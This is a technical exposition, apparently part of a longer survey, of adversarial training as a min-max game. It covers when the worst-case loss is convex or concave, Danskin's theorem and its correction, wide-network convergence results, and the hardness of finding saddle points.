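A linear classifier with labels y = ±1 predicts the sign of the score w·x + b. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right. Training minimises a convex, decreasing function ℓ of the margin, such as the logistic loss ℓ(m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). For a fixed perturbation δ, the margin on the attacked input is linear in (w, b), and a convex function of a linear function is convex. Averages and maxima of convex functions are also convex, so the worst-case loss φ is convex in (w, b).

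If the adversary may change each pixel by at most ε, φ has a closed form. A perturbation changes the margin by y w·δ, which is a sum with one term per pixel, so the adversary can treat each pixel separately. Its best choice is δⱼ = −yε sign(wⱼ), which lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|. Over all pixels the margin falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and therefore

φ(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ε‖w‖₁ ).

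For instance, let w = (2, −1), b = 0, x = (0.5, 0.2), y = +1 and ε = 0.1. The margin is 0.8, the attack lowers it by 0.3, and the logistic loss rises from 0.37 to 0.47. The reduction can be much larger with many pixels. If each of 784 pixels has a weight of size 0.05 and ε is 0.3, the attack lowers the margin by 11.8.

The same reasoning gives (|w·x + b − y| + ε‖w‖₁)² for the worst-case squared loss on one example. With more than two classes, the cross-entropy of a linear model and its maximum over δ are still convex in the parameters, but the maximum has no equally simple formula because a perturbation changes all the scores at once.

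The fast gradient sign method is an exact attack on a two-class linear model because its single step gives the worst-case perturbation, δⱼ = −yε sign(wⱼ). The average attack shortfall s̄ is then zero, and the bound for a best-responding attacker becomes φ(θ̄) − min φ ≤ R_θ/T. Averaging the iterates of a linear classifier is therefore safe. The same structure also makes these models easy to study in other ways. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues describe exactly what adversarial training of a linear classifier converges to when the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in a fixed ratio, for any convex, non-increasing loss (*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*).

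The score has to be linear in the parameters, but it doesn't have to be linear in the perturbation δ. If we freeze every layer of a network except the last, the score is w·h(x + δ), where w is the last layer's weights and h is the fixed function computed by the frozen layers. This score is linear in w, so the loss is convex in w and averaging the last layer's weights is still valid. Finding the worst δ is hard again, because the score can depend on δ in a complicated way.

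The guarantee for θ̄ is relative to the best parameters of the same model, but a model simple enough to have a convex loss may be too simple for any parameters to make it robust. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against projected gradient attacks ended up predicting the same class for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Larger networks reached a lower loss on attacked images.

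### Two weights are enough to break convexity

The loss can be non-convex even for a network with one hidden unit and no activation function. Such a network has two weights, a and b, and predicts abx. With a single training example x = 1 whose correct output is 1, the squared loss is (ab − 1)². This loss is 0 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and at (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), which is impossible for a convex function.

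An adversary does not change this. If it may move x by up to ε < 1, the formula for the squared loss gives

φ(a, b) = (|ab − 1| + ε|ab|)².

With ε = 0.1, both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) attain the minimum, 0.01. Their average still has a loss of 1.

Real networks have the same problem because the order of their hidden units is arbitrary. Two ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for input z, can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Swapping the two units leaves the function unchanged but changes the incoming weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). Averaging the two networks' weights therefore gives incoming weights of (0, 0), and the resulting network outputs 0 for every x.

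The loss cannot be convex if a hidden layer with m units can reach a lower loss than a layer with one. The m units can be ordered in m! ways, all with the same loss. If the loss were convex, averaging the weights over all these orderings would give a loss no higher than the original. But in that average every unit has the same weights, so the layer computes no more than a single unit could. Convexity would therefore imply that a network with one hidden unit can match the best network with m.

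Averaging the predictions of the models at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would give the right answer, but averaging their weights does not. A single training run is less likely to mix such distant solutions. Any continuous path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must pass through a = 0, where the loss is 1, so a run that takes small downhill steps stays on one side. It can still move along the curve ab = 1, where the loss is zero. Averaging (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) gives (1.25, 1.25), with a loss of 0.32, but averaging the closer points (1.1, 0.909) and (0.909, 1.1) gives a loss below 0.0001. Over short distances the loss is nearly convex along the curve, which helps explain how weight averaging can improve deep networks in practice even without a global guarantee.

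### Danskin's theorem and its correction

Convexity in θ also determines what the trainer's gradient means. Let δ* be an exact maximiser of L(θ, δ) at the current θ, and let g be the gradient of L(θ, δ*) with respect to θ. For any other parameters θ′,

φ(θ′) ≥ L(θ′, δ*) ≥ L(θ, δ*) + g·(θ′ − θ) = φ(θ) + g·(θ′ − θ).

The first step holds because φ is a maximum, the second because a convex function lies on or above its tangents, and the third because δ* attains the maximum exactly. A vector g that satisfies this inequality for every θ′ is a subgradient of φ, and this is the only property of the trainer's gradient that the regret proof uses. If the attack falls short of the maximum by s, the inequality holds with φ(θ) − s in place of φ(θ).

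*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the full convex version of Danskin's theorem: the subgradients of φ at θ are exactly the weighted averages of the gradients at all the maximisers. (In that paper the model is a Gaussian distribution, whose loss is not convex in the mean and covariance, so the analysis uses other variables.)

Mądry and colleagues state in an appendix corollary that any nonzero negative gradient at a maximiser is a descent direction for φ. The earlier example θδ contradicts this, but only at the minimum of φ, where no descent direction exists. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that a step in this direction can raise the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate.

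The corollary can also fail away from a minimum. Give the trainer two parameters u and v, let δ lie between −1 and 1, and take

L(u, v, δ) = u + 2δv, so that φ(u, v) = u + 2|v|.

At (0, 0) every δ is a maximiser. The gradient at δ = 1 is (1, 2), and a step of size η against it leads to (−η, −2η), where the worst-case loss φ is −η + 4η = 3η. This is higher than at (0, 0) for every η > 0. Yet (0, 0) is not a minimum, because a step to (−η, 0) lowers φ to −η. The loss is linear in each player's choice, so this can happen even in a convex-concave game.

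The corollary's proof takes h to be the gradient at one maximiser, shows that φ rises in the direction h, and wrongly concludes that φ falls in the direction −h. This would follow if φ were smooth at θ, but φ is a maximum, so its slope in the direction −h is the largest value of −h·∇L over all the maximisers. In the example, the maximiser δ = −1 contributes −(1, 2)·(1, −2) = 3, so φ also rises in the direction −h.

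Even if exact ties between perturbations are rare, a fixed step size causes the same problem near a tie. At v = 0.01 the only maximiser is δ = 1, but any step size above about 0.013 overshoots v = 0 by enough to raise φ.

Latorre and colleagues propose a corrected step, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which combines the gradients from several attacks. In the example, averaging the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 gives (1, 0), and a step in the opposite direction lowers φ. On the CIFAR-10 set of small colour photographs, DDi was more stable than standard training and gained robustness faster early on. But standard training did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside each layer), and Latorre and colleagues report that current theory cannot explain why.

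DDi did less well on text, where *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested it on a classifier of film reviews. Under one standard word-substitution attack, the model appeared to keep 56.5% accuracy, but training had made it so overconfident that the attack's search no longer worked properly. When the attacker searched for substitutions on a copy with rescaled confidence and then tried them on the original, accuracy fell to 18.4%, about the same as for an ordinarily trained model.

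The averaging guarantee for convex losses does not depend on the corollary. A network without convexity has neither the subgradient inequality nor guaranteed descent.

Inexact attacks add another difficulty. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends Danskin's theorem to losses with kinks, but still requires at least one exact maximiser. A suboptimal perturbation can produce a zero gradient and halt training at bad parameters, as happens with L = θδ when the attack returns δ = 0. Mądry and colleagues dealt with local maxima by restricting the adversary to a region where the local maximum is the global one, so their argument covers robustness only to perturbations in that region.

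### Very wide networks are almost linear

Some networks come close to having a convex loss. Near its random starting weights W₀, a network's output is roughly

f(W, x) ≈ f(W₀, x) + ∇f(W₀, x)·(W − W₀),

which is linear in W. The approximation improves with the number of hidden units per layer, called the width m, because a wide network can change its output substantially while each weight moves very little. For a two-layer network with a smooth activation function and suitable scaling, the error is of order R²/√m if the weights move a total distance R. With R = 5 and constants ignored, that is 0.79 for a thousand units and 0.025 for a million.

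Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) used this to analyse adversarial training in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. They assume that the loss is smooth, is convex in the network's output and has bounded slope, and that all inputs, attacked or not, have length 1. The attack can be any rule, even a discontinuous one, that picks an allowed perturbation given the current weights. The loss at W under that attack, L_A(W), is at most φ(W) and can be much lower.

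Their main theorem covers ReLU networks with H hidden layers of width m. The first and last weight matrices stay fixed, and after each step the trainer projects every other matrix back to within R/√m of its starting value. Call this allowed region B(R), and let τ be the tolerance (ε is already the size of the attack). If m is at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ and of order d², where d is the input dimension, then with high probability a run of order R²H²/τ² steps satisfies

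min over t of L_A(Wₜ) ≤ min over W in B(R) of φ(W) + τ.

The proof repeats the regret calculation for gradient descent, but adds an error term to the tangent inequality because the loss is only nearly convex. The error shrinks roughly like m^(−1/6), where m is the network width, so halving it takes about 64 times the width. With two layers, R = 1, and τ = 0.1, the proof requires a width of about 6.6 × 10¹¹ units if all hidden constants equal 1.

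For two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, Gao and colleagues drop the projection and need a width of only order R⁴/τ². But their theorem compares the training run with the best weights near the initialization, and those weights might not be robust. To prove that robust weights exist near the initialization, they need a much wider network. For the squared ReLU activation, their explicit bound on the width grows like (1/τ)^(d+1), where d is the input dimension. This factor is 10⁷⁸⁵ for the 784-pixel digits with τ = 0.1.

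Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on d. They study two-layer networks with ordinary ReLU units, train only the hidden weights, and need no projection. The loss must be convex and have slope at most 1, and the training inputs must be well separated. If every two inputs are at least Δ apart and the adversary can move each by at most r, the separation is measured by

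γ = Δ(Δ − 2r).

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the network's width is at least a certain polynomial in d and (n/τ)^(1/γ), training reaches L_A(Wₜ) ≤ τ at some step, with a probability that approaches 1 as that width grows.

For random inputs, Δ is about 1.22. With r = 0.05 this gives γ ≈ 1.38 and 1/γ ≈ 0.73, which is harmless. But if two training images are only 0.2 apart, γ is 0.02 and 1/γ is 50. Zhang and colleagues measured distances for 500 CIFAR-10 images and found very few too close to a neighbour. They suggest removing such images and accepting errors on them.

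The first of the proof's two parts is a construction of robust weights near the initial weights. For each training example, a polynomial of the similarity between that example and the input can be close to 1 for perturbed copies of the example and close to 0 for perturbed copies of all the others. Multiplying each polynomial by its example's label and adding the results gives a function that fits all the perturbed data, and a wide network can approximate this function.

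Second, they show that the network behaves like a simpler one in which each hidden unit stays on or off for a given input exactly as it was at the start. This simpler network is linear in W. The two differ by at most order R²/m^(1/6) on every allowed input at once, which matters because the adversary would exploit any exception. The regret argument then gives a bound on the average loss along the run:

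(1/T) Σ L_A(Wₜ) ≤ φ(W*) + τ

for every W* close enough to the starting weights.

Ordinary networks may not stay in this near-linear region. Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust digit classifiers and found that the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Training starts with random weights in every filter, so the weights have to move far from their initial values to produce this result.

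### Why a weak attack blocks the step to the averaged weights

Gao and colleagues prove a bound on the lowest loss during training, and Zhang and colleagues bound both the lowest and the average loss. Both results concern the loss against the attack used in training, and neither bounds the loss of the averaged weights W̄.

Near-linearity supplies part of what is missing. Suppose that all the iterates stay in a region where the network differs from its linear version by at most κ on every allowed input, and that the loss has slope at most 1. Replace the network by its linear version, apply Jensen's inequality, and switch back. Each switch costs at most κ, so

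φ(W̄) ≤ (1/T) Σ φ(Wₜ) + 2κ = (1/T) Σ L_A(Wₜ) + s̄ + 2κ,

where s̄ is again the average amount by which the attack fell short of the maximum. Combining this with the bound on the average loss gives

φ(W̄) ≤ φ(W*) + τ + s̄ + 2κ.

More steps reduce τ, within limits set by the width, and a wider network reduces κ, but neither reduces s̄. If the attacks were perfect, the averaged weights of a wide enough network would be nearly as robust as any weights near the initial weights. The bound can be useless when the attacks are weak, even if the recorded training loss is tiny.

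L_A, the loss under the attack used in training, need not be convex even when L is, because the attack changes with the weights. We therefore can't generally avoid s̄ by evaluating W̄ only against that attack. Suppose one perturbation raises the loss to 1 for every model and all the others leave it at 0, but the attack finds the harmful perturbation only when the parameter w is near 0. A run that spends half its time at w = −1 and half at w = 1 then records zero loss, while the same attack produces a loss of 1 at the average, w̄ = 0. The average is no less robust than the iterates, since the true worst-case loss is 1 everywhere, but the attack missed the harmful perturbation during training.

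Large shortfalls occur in practice. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with the one-step fast gradient sign attack. It classified 95.1% of test images correctly under that attack, but none under projected gradient attacks with the same per-pixel limit.

### Choosing variables that make the loss convex

Convexity depends on the choice of variables. The loss (ab − 1)² is not convex in a and b, but it is convex in their product p = ab, where it becomes (p − 1)². The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have p = 1, so averaging their values of p still gives the minimum loss.

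A two-layer ReLU network allows a similar change of variables. Its output is Σ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x). Each hidden unit contributes uᵣ·x, where uᵣ = aᵣwᵣ, on the training examples where it is active, and nothing on the others. If we fix which examples activate each unit, the output on the training set is linear in the vectors uᵣ, and so are the constraints that keep these activity patterns fixed. Training can therefore be written as a single convex problem with two vectors for every possible pattern, one for positive aᵣ and one for negative. If the network is wide enough, solving this problem gives the global optimum.

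With 100 examples in 10 dimensions, there can be more than three trillion patterns, so a practical method has to work with a sample of them.

An adversary complicates this further because a perturbation can switch a unit on or off. We can prevent this by requiring wᵣ·xᵢ ≥ ε‖wᵣ‖₁ where unit r should be active on example i, and wᵣ·xᵢ ≤ −ε‖wᵣ‖₁ where it should not. These constraints are convex, and they make the network linear in δ throughout the allowed cube around each training example. The closed form for linear classifiers therefore applies to each example, with the sum of the active vectors in place of w, and robust training under these constraints is a convex problem.

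The solution of the convex program has a valid guarantee on its worst-case loss over the training set, but it may not be the best two-layer network. The constraints exclude any network with a unit that switches inside one of the cubes, and a larger ε excludes more networks. The guarantee for averaging applies only to the vectors uᵣ, and averaging the original weights aᵣ and wᵣ can still fail. No equally simple substitution works for deeper networks, because they multiply weights across several layers.

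### Hidden convexity

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, use convexity in the outputs without changing the variables. They study games in which each player controls a neural network and the loss is strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's. A strongly convex function curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. They call this structure hidden because the loss is neither convex nor concave in the weights.

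Gradient steps on the weights can exploit this structure as long as small changes in the weights can still produce every small change in the outputs. The game then satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for each player, so a player's gradient can vanish only when that player has no better move anywhere. In the two-weight example, half the squared length of the gradient of (ab − 1)² equals 2(a² + b²) times the loss. The gradient is therefore a useful guide except near (0, 0), which is the average of the two perfect solutions. At that point the gradient is zero although the loss is 1.

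Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that wide networks with suitable random starting weights avoid the places where the condition breaks down. They bound the total length of the players' path and prove that it ends before reaching such a place. In their main theorem, both players train two-layer networks with smooth activation functions and take turns making gradient steps. If a saddle point exists and the width is of order n³/d, up to logarithms and a factor for the curvature, the players converge to a saddle point exponentially fast with high probability. For n = 60,000 images of d = 784 pixels, n³/d is about 2.8 × 10¹¹.

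The theorem concerns the last iterate and does not use averaging. When the iterates converge, their average converges to the same point, but its error shrinks only like 1/T because the early iterates stay in the average.

The result does not yet cover ordinary adversarial training. It assumes a separate network for each player, as does their second theorem, in which both players choose inputs to fixed random networks. In adversarial training, the trainer changes a network's weights and the adversary changes the inputs to that same network, so the output f(θ, x + δ) depends on both choices at once.

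## Is the loss concave in the perturbation?

The loss is concave in δ if, for fixed parameters, the average of any two perturbations gives a loss at least as high as the average of their separate losses. Common training losses rarely have this property. For a linear classifier, they are convex in both δ and the parameters, because the margin y(w·(x + δ) + b) is linear in each when the other is held fixed.

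The earlier classifier, with w = (2, −1), has a margin of 0.8 on the clean input. The worst attack lowers the margin to 0.5, and the opposite attack raises it to 1.1. The logistic losses under these attacks are 0.474 and 0.287, with a mean of 0.381. But the two perturbations average to zero, and the loss at zero perturbation is only 0.371.

ReLU networks have the same problem. Where no unit switches on or off, the network's scores are linear in its input. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the loss is convex in the input in these regions. It can bend downwards only at inputs where a unit switches.

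A convex function reaches its maximum over a cube at a corner, and a cube with one dimension for each of 784 pixels has about 10²³⁶ corners. In a two-class linear model, the signs of the weights identify the corner with the highest loss. Deep networks have no such shortcut. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard.

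### One example, then two

For a linear model with a single training example and a loss that decreases with the margin, the loss is quasi-concave in δ. This is weaker than concavity, but it is all that Sion's theorem requires. It holds because the attacks that raise the loss to at least a given level are those that push the margin below some threshold, and these form a convex set.

Quasi-concavity can fail when the loss is averaged over two training examples. Suppose w = 1, both inputs are x = 0 with label +1, and the adversary may move each input by up to 1. The joint attack (−1, +1) gives logistic losses of 1.313 and 0.313, with a mean of 0.813. The attack (+1, −1) gives the same mean. Halfway between the two attacks, both inputs are at 0 and the mean loss is 0.693, but quasi-concavity would require at least 0.813.

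Concavity in the perturbation is sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary. Two-class linear models with a smooth, strictly decreasing convex loss have a saddle point without it whenever some parameters minimise the worst-case loss φ. If none of the minimiser's weights is zero, the worst attack is unique, and Danskin's theorem implies that the loss against that fixed attack has zero gradient in the parameters. The loss is convex in the parameters, so no other parameters do better against this attack. The attack is already the worst one for the minimiser, so the pair is a saddle point. If some weight is zero, changing the corresponding pixel does not affect the loss, and the same argument works with a suitable perturbation of that pixel within the allowed range.

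### A game without a saddle point

The squared loss is not monotone, and a game that uses it may have no equilibrium. Suppose the correct output for an input x is x itself, and a regression model predicts x − w, where the offset w is its only parameter. If the adversary shifts the input by δ, the model's error is δ − w and its loss is (w − δ)². This is the matching game again, now with w and δ both between −1 and 1. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) uses the version on [0, 1] as its example of a min-max problem with no solution.

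For any w, the adversary's best shift is the endpoint farther from w, so φ(w) = (1 + |w|)², which has its minimum of 1 at w = 0. If the adversary commits first, the trainer can set w = δ, and the loss is 0. The min-max value is therefore 1 and the max-min value is 0, so every pair (w, δ) has a duality gap of at least 1.

If the trainer takes gradient steps of size 0.05 against an adversary that always responds with the worst shift, the parameter soon alternates between about 0.053 and −0.053, and the attacks alternate between −1 and +1. Each iterate has a worst-case loss of 1.11. The averaged parameter is 0, which has the optimal worst-case loss of 1. But the averaged attack is also 0, which does no damage to a model at w = 0.

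An adversary that uses gradient ascent does much worse. If w starts at 0 and δ at 0.1, and both players take steps of size 0.05, the adversary moves away from the trainer and the trainer follows at the same speed. The distance between them stays at 0.1 until δ reaches its limit of 1, and then the trainer catches up. The run ends at w = δ = 1 with a training loss of 0, although the worst-case loss at w = 1 is 4, the highest in the game. Averaging the iterates does not help, because the average also approaches 1 as the run gets longer. The adversary has high regret because δ = −1 would have produced a much higher loss, but gradient ascent never finds it.

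### What the peaks look like in trained networks

Mądry and colleagues examined this half of the problem on several networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. For individual test images, they started projected gradient ascent from 100,000 random points in the allowed cube and ran it from each point until the loss levelled off. The final losses were tightly concentrated, without outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

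The peaks were far apart, at distances close to those between random points in the cube, and the angles between them were close to 90°. For digits with ε = 0.3, two random points in the cube are typically about 6.9 apart, while opposite corners are 16.8 apart.

The loss was convex along the line between two peaks, but averaging perturbations requires it to be concave. In the middle of the line, the loss was lower than at the ends by a constant factor, though still well above the loss at a random point. So the mean of two strong attacks on these networks is weaker than either attack.

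Averaging many attacks may give a weaker attack than averaging two. If k perturbations have equal length and are at right angles to each other, their mean is shorter by a factor of √k, so the mean of 100 such attacks is a tenth as long and lies close to the clean image. Mądry and colleagues measured the loss only between pairs of peaks, and against a fixed network. In training, the network changes between attacks on the same image, and those attacks may resemble each other more than independent restarts do, so their mean may shrink less.

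The measurements are more encouraging for the parameters. If the loss is convex in θ, a best-responding attacker only has to come close to the maximum, and it does not matter which of many equally high peaks it finds. But every run of the attack may still miss a higher peak. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that projected gradient attacks nearly always succeeded on images where the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer was small, but that their success rate fell sharply as this minimum approached ε. A network could therefore look robust only because many of its adversarial examples need perturbations close to ε in size.

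The shape of the loss also depends on how the network was trained. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports how far the loss departs from its linear approximation within the cube, for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The departure was of order 10 when training used one or two attack steps per update, and of order 0.1 when it used four or more.

Near-linearity would rescue the averaged attack, at least against a fixed model. Suppose the loss at θ stays within κ of a linear function of δ. Replacing the loss by that function, averaging, and switching back costs κ each way, so

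L(θ, δ̄) ≥ (1/T) Σ L(θ, δₜ) − 2κ.

With κ = 0.1, the averaged attack is at most 0.2 weaker than the individual attacks were on average. But a small duality gap requires this inequality to hold for the parameters that do best against δ̄, and those could belong to a network that was never trained against a strong attack. The measurements cover only the networks that training produced.

The scale of the inputs matters too. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) simulates attacks on two-layer networks with two-dimensional inputs. With inputs of scale 0.01, the adversary's problem had a single local optimum, even when the perturbation could be ten times as large as the input. Larger inputs produced many local optima, and the attack took many steps to escape bad regions unless the perturbations were relatively small. These simulations accompany a theory of the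 initial phase of training, so the results may not hold for a trained network.

### Linearising the loss

The most direct way to obtain concavity is to replace the loss by its tangent at the clean input,

ℓ(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓℓ(θ, x, y).

A linear function is concave, and its maximum over the cube is ℓ + ε‖∇ₓℓ‖₁. The fast gradient sign method finds the maximising δ exactly in one step.

For a linear classifier, the tangent approximation gives the correct worst-case perturbation but underestimates the resulting loss, because a convex loss lies above its tangents. In the earlier example, the approximation gives a worst-case loss of 0.464, while the true value is 0.474.

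A less obvious cost is that the linearised objective need not be convex in θ, even for a linear model. For one example with x = 1 and y = +1, it is

log(1 + e⁻ʷ) + ε|w|/(1 + eʷ).

With ε = 0.8, the linearised worst-case loss is 0.682 at w = 0.1 and 0.549 at w = 0.9. The mean of these two values is 0.616, but the loss at the midpoint w = 0.5 is higher, at 0.625, so the linearised loss is not convex in w. The true worst-case loss of the same model is convex. Linearising the loss to make the game concave in δ can therefore remove the convexity that justified averaging the parameters. Most implementations avoid this by using the linearised loss only to choose the attack and then computing the ordinary loss on the attacked input.

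The larger problem is that the linear approximation may be inaccurate. Mądry and colleagues found that for small ε the loss is often linear enough for the one-step attack to come close to the stronger one. For large ε, networks overfitted to one-step attacks, as the CIFAR-10 network in the previous section did. This is consistent with the local-linearity measurements, where training with one or two steps left the loss too strongly curved for a linear approximation to be accurate.

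Testing with one-step attacks hides the failure. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.7. No classifier can be that robust, because an adversary that can shift each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

### Charging the adversary for distance

Sinha and colleagues drop the hard limit on the perturbation and make the adversary pay for distance. With a quadratic price, the adversary maximises

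ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) − (γ/2)‖δ‖².

Suppose the gradient of ℓ with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then curves upward by at most L in any direction, and the penalty subtracts γ from this curvature. For γ ≥ L the adversary's objective is concave, and for γ > L it is strongly concave, so it has a single maximum and gradient ascent reaches it quickly. If the loss is also convex in θ, the penalised game is convex-concave, and the averaging theorem applies to both players.

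In the matching game, the adversary's objective becomes (w − δ)² − (γ/2)δ², and L is 2. With γ = 4, the best reply to w is δ = −w if it is within the limits, and the trainer's worst-case objective is 2w². There is now a saddle point at (0, 0). w = 0 is also the right parameter for the original game, but the adversary applies no perturbation at this equilibrium.

The penalty limits the size of attacks more generally. At the adversary's optimum, the gradient of the loss equals γδ. If gradients have length at most G, the perturbation has length at most G/γ, and hence at most G/L. To allow the largest attack on a digit, of length 8.4, the loss would have to be so nearly linear that its gradient changes by at most G over that distance. This is why Sinha and colleagues promise only "small to moderate" robustness.

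The condition also restricts the model. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, L is ‖w‖²/4, so a weight vector of norm 10 requires γ ≥ 25. The condition excludes ReLU networks, because their gradients jump where a unit switches on or off. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activation functions instead.

In return, the method gives a certificate, which is an upper bound on the expected loss under any data distribution that the adversary can reach from the training data at an average cost of at most ρ per example. The bound is γρ plus the average penalised maximum. In the matching game, moving to δ = ±1 has a cost of 1/2. For w = 0 and ρ = 1/2, the bound is 2 when γ = 4, while the true maximum is 1. Lowering γ to 2, the smallest value for which the penalised loss is concave, makes the bound exact. Because ρ limits only the average cost, the adversary may use most of the budget on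 a few images, unlike an adversary with a limit per pixel.

If the loss is not convex in θ, Sinha and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point of the penalised worst-case loss, where its gradient is zero. The average squared gradient shrinks like 1/√T, apart from an error that depends on how accurately each attack solves the adversary's problem. That error does not shrink with T, and its bound grows like 1/(γ − L) as γ approaches L, so the guarantee is weakest at the most robust setting the theory allows. Training with their implementation took five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

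### A finite list of attacks

The adversary can also choose from a short list of attacks δ₁, …, δ_k. The largest of k losses equals

max over p of Σ pⱼ L(θ, δⱼ),

where the weights pⱼ are non-negative and add up to one. As Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization*, nothing is lost in this step, because a linear function of the weights reaches its maximum when all the weight is on one item. The objective is linear in p, and hence concave, whatever the network looks like.

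With the list {−1, +1}, the matching game becomes

p(w + 1)² + (1 − p)(w − 1)² = w² + 1 + 2w(2p − 1),

where p is the weight on −1. It has a saddle point at w = 0 and p = 1/2, with a loss of 1. Averaging the two attacks as pixel changes produced a harmless attack, but averaging their weights preserves the damage, because p describes a probability distribution over perturbations.

A short list of moves also makes low regret easy to achieve without gradient ascent. For losses between 0 and 1, Freund and Schapire's bound on average regret is about 0.022 for ten moves and 10,000 rounds.

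However, the guarantee covers only the attacks on the list. In *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) tried to represent the whole cube with ten attacks per image, one aimed at each of ten labels, and trained against the worst. Those attacks depend on the network's weights, so the list changes at every step, and the loss can stop being convex in θ. If the attacks use sign steps, they can also jump when θ changes slightly, which would violate the smoothness that the convergence theorem assumes.

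The results were good but not clearly due to the concave formulation. Against a 40-step projected gradient attack with ε = 0.4, Nouiehed and colleagues' network kept 94.2% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. But the Mądry network was trained for ε = 0.35, and a competing method trained for ε = 0.40 reached 94.1%.

### Assuming strong concavity

In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) describe the adversary's problem as typically non-concave, but their convergence proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave on the cube around each training example.

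The assumption would make attacks much easier to check. Wang and colleagues measure the quality of an attack by

c(δ) = max over δ′ of (δ′ − δ)·∇L = ε‖∇L‖₁ − δ·∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input at the attacked image and δ′ ranges over the cube. This is the largest gain that the tangent at δ promises, and one gradient computation is enough to evaluate it. A concave function lies below its tangents, so the attack falls short of the true maximum by at most c(δ). The average of c over a run would then bound s̄, the average attack shortfall, which is otherwise so hard to measure. If the loss is strongly concave with curvature at least μ, the squared distance from δ to the unique best attack is also at most c(δ)/μ, so a good attack gives the trainer nearly the right gradient.

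Without concavity, a small c(δ) guarantees very little. In the matching game, for example, c(δ) is zero whenever δ = w, even though the attack does no damage there.

Strong concavity would also give the loss a single local maximum in the cube, but Mądry and colleagues found many, far apart. The cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network cannot be strongly concave in the perturbation, because it is convex in any region where no unit switches on or off. Smooth activation functions remove this contradiction but do not by themselves make the loss concave.

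The measure is still useful in practice. Wang and colleagues sorted attacked test images for an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network into 20 groups by their value of c, and groups with lower values had higher loss and lower accuracy. They also found that strong attacks mattered mainly late in training. Using the one-step attack for the first 20 of 120 epochs made the final network more robust than using a ten-step attack throughout, so they recommend strengthening the attack gradually. These correlations and comparisons come from trained networks and do not depend on the proof's assumption.

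*Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) analyzes convergence for a network of cooperating learners, with and without concavity in δ. If the loss is strongly concave in δ, each best attack is unique, the worst-case loss is differentiable, and training approaches an approximate stationary point of that loss. Without concavity, training is only guaranteed to reach a point near an approximate stationary point.

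### What can be proved without concavity

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that when the loss is neither convex in θ nor concave in δ, it is NP-hard to decide whether an approximate saddle point exists, even for smooth losses and a fixed error tolerance.

They therefore use a local notion of equilibrium, a pair from which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most r. Here ε is a tolerance, not the size of an attack. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, such a pair always exists on a compact convex set when r is below √(2ε/L), which is about 0.14 for L = 1 and ε = 0.01. Finding the pair is as hard as any problem in PPAD. Problems in this class, such as finding fixed points and Nash equilibria, always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast algorithm that works for all of them.

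This hardness proof relied on joint constraints, under which one player's choice restricts the other's. Adversarial training has no such constraints, since the allowed perturbations are the same for every θ. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that the proof applies even when the loss is concave in the second player's variable, a case that is tractable when the constraints are separate. The hardness could therefore have come from the constraints alone.

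Several results in 2026 ruled this out:

- In February, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved PPAD-hardness with separate constraints. The exponential lower bound on queries followed in May.
- In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, showed that the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic losses in which each variable appears in at most three terms.
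- In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, treated games with one number per player. Every deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case, so a tolerance 10,000 times smaller can require 100 times as many.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni contrast this with ordinary minimisation, where suitable gradient steps keep lowering the loss, so the loss can be used to measure progress. Gradient descent-ascent has no such measure in general, which fits its tendency to cycle.

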